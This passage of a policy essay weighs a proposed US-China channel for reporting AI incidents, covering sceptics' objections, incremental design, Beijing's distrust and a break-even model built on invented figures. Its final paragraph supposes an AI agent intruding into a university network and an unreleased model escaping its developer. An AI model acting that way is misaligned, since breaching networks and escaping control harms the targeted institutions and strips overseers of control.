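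A single figure for *D* cannot cover both a false report about a booking system and one that delays the response to a blockade. Officials should probably run the test separately for civilian and military notices, and they might find that only the civilian part of the channel is worth having with an insincere counterpart.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics worry first about false reassurance. An American commander who thinks the line to Beijing works might take a risk he would otherwise avoid, or wait for an explanation that is not coming. The remedy is to plan as if nobody will answer. Although this is easy to write into a procedure, staff will find it harder to keep planning that way after a year of successful test messages.

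Another complaint is that Beijing gains diplomatically while giving up very little. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has long wanted an official AI dialogue because it sees one as a way to gain access to American technology. An agreement also presents China as Washington's equal in AI, and so far Beijing has only had to agree to one sentence in a list of summit results.

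Sceptics add that Beijing can later threaten to suspend the channel to win concessions. The two complaints seem to conflict, because a government gains little by threatening to end something it values more than the other side does. But Beijing might value the announcement and care little about the channel's daily operation, in which case it already has what it wanted and can still make the threat. Washington could weaken the threat by refusing ever to offer anything to restart the channel, but an administration facing a live AI incident might not hold to that.

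McGuire's deepest objection is that competition leaves little room for cooperation. He puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI and argues that Beijing will not accept or obey meaningful limits while it hopes to close the gap. He wants Washington to keep any dialogue strictly on safety while tightening export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If China were far behind and feared reprisal, he argues, it would have a reason to negotiate seriously.

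This is weak as an argument against an incident channel for two reasons. McGuire is mostly concerned with agreements that limit what China can build, which he compares to arms control and considers impossible to verify. A notice limits nothing, and the victim can verify its most useful part. He also assumes that a wider gap would make Beijing more cooperative. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, has argued the reverse about military power. He says China cannot be as open as the United States in building crisis mechanisms because it is weaker. If Hu's reasoning carries over to AI, the pressure McGuire recommends would make Chinese officials more secretive about their accidents. Hu's account fits China's past behaviour at least as well as McGuire's.

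According to VOA, McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, but that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the two countries might be able to set up a channel for notices but not agree to the inspections that would expose a false notice.

### The case for starting thin

The opposing view accepts most of this and concludes that the channel should start small. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states almost never start by negotiating comprehensive rules for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow practical steps and built on them. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because accidents in those fields are harder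 to hide than AI accidents.

A closer precedent comes from the 1950s, when the United States and China did not recognise each other and President Dwight D. Eisenhower's administration repeatedly threatened nuclear attack. The two governments still agreed to regular talks, which continued until 1971. The talks may have been what Freeman and McFarland call "little more than structured shouting matches", but they are credited with lowering the risk of war on several occasions, and they did not require either side to think the other sincere. They were also quiet, which made them a poor target for a public protest.

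Negotiators seem to have chosen a similar order for the AI channel. *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* ("US and China discuss an AI cooperation framework around the Shenzhen APEC summit"), a South Korean report by 최, cites sources who told the South China Morning Post in October that the two sides wanted a basic framework first and would settle operating details later. Disagreements over scope and timing had already delayed the talks planned after the May summit, so waiting for a complete agreement could take years.

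The channel could start with two telephone numbers, a short form and a weekly test message. Once the tests worked, officials could add the monthly summary of minor incidents, then deadlines for answering, and then a joint review after the first serious case. Each step would be easy to abandon. By the time the two sides discussed a review, Washington would have its own evidence about *q*.

A limited channel might never expand, and both governments might cite it as a reason to do no more. Karson and Koh recommend provisions for renewal, which could help. If the agreement lapsed after two years unless both sides renewed it, officials would have to ask whether anyone had used it. A renewal date would also give Beijing a scheduled opportunity to seek concessions, so Washington should be willing to let the agreement expire.

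CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) concedes that China has complied poorly with earlier agreements, including the 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argues that if Beijing withdraws from talks or grandstands, it will look uncooperative and Washington will look responsible. That benefit is modest, because Beijing would blame the arms sale or the chip restrictions for the suspension, and many governments would believe it.

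### Beijing's doubts about Washington

Chinese officials have to run the same test on American notices, and they have reasons to choose a low *q*. When reporters asked Trump whether he had discussed cybersecurity with Xi in Beijing in May, he said he had and that Xi "talked about attacks that we did", according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A Chinese official who had heard the American president speak so casually about American hacking would not take the next accident notice on trust.

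The wider complaint is that Washington wants to manage the risks of AI together with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, made this point in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

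American officials hardly dispute Cui's description. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the understanding on human control had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said Washington was curtailing China's remote access to advanced chips. Rivals can compete and still report accidents honestly, as Washington and Moscow did. But a reader in Beijing could take McGuire's combination of safety talks and "maximum pressure" as evidence that the talks are part of the pressure.

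Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. If an American company reported a Chinese customer's misuse of its cloud, Chinese officials could see the notice as preparation for another restriction, even if the company was trying to prevent an attack.

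With invented figures again, suppose Beijing sets *D* at 20 because it fears that a false American notice could cover an operation by a more advanced hacking force. If *B* is 10, *L* is 1 and *U* is 6, Beijing would need half of all American notices to be true to break even. Washington, with its lower *D*, could break even without any honest notices from China. But Washington's *U* depends on Chinese officials reading what it sends. If Beijing decided the channel was not worth having and stopped reading, *U* would fall to zero and the American break-even point would return to 40 per cent. Being caught in a lie would therefore embarrass Washington and also reduce the value of every truthful notice it sent afterwards.

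### Early signs of good faith

Some evidence of sincerity could appear within months. The easiest step is for each government to give the other the name of an office, a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at night. Neither has to publish these details, but both should be willing to confirm publicly that they have exchanged them. A government that still hasn't named a contact six months after agreeing to set up a channel is either divided about it or not serious.

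Drills are more informative. The newsletter on Chinese AI policy reports that Xiao Qian has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and the two desks could begin with an unannounced test message at an awkward hour. An answer within 15 minutes would show that someone was there and had permission to reply, but not that the same person would be allowed to reply, or to tell the truth, in a real emergency. A test during a dispute would be better evidence. If the trade truce lapsed on 10 January and the Chinese desk acknowledged a message the next morning, that would be stronger evidence than a year of answered drills in quiet times. The American desk should expect the same test when Beijing is angry for good reason.

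The strongest early sign of sincerity would be a notice that embarrasses its sender. Beijing might report that an agent from a state-backed laboratory had entered an American university's network before anyone there noticed. Washington might disclose a similar escape by an American company's unreleased model before the press found out. A government could still send one such notice to earn trust for a later lie, but it would have to give something up. It would give up more if the incident involved its own agencies, if the other side was unlikely to have discovered it, and if the notice arrived while there was still time to stop the agent.
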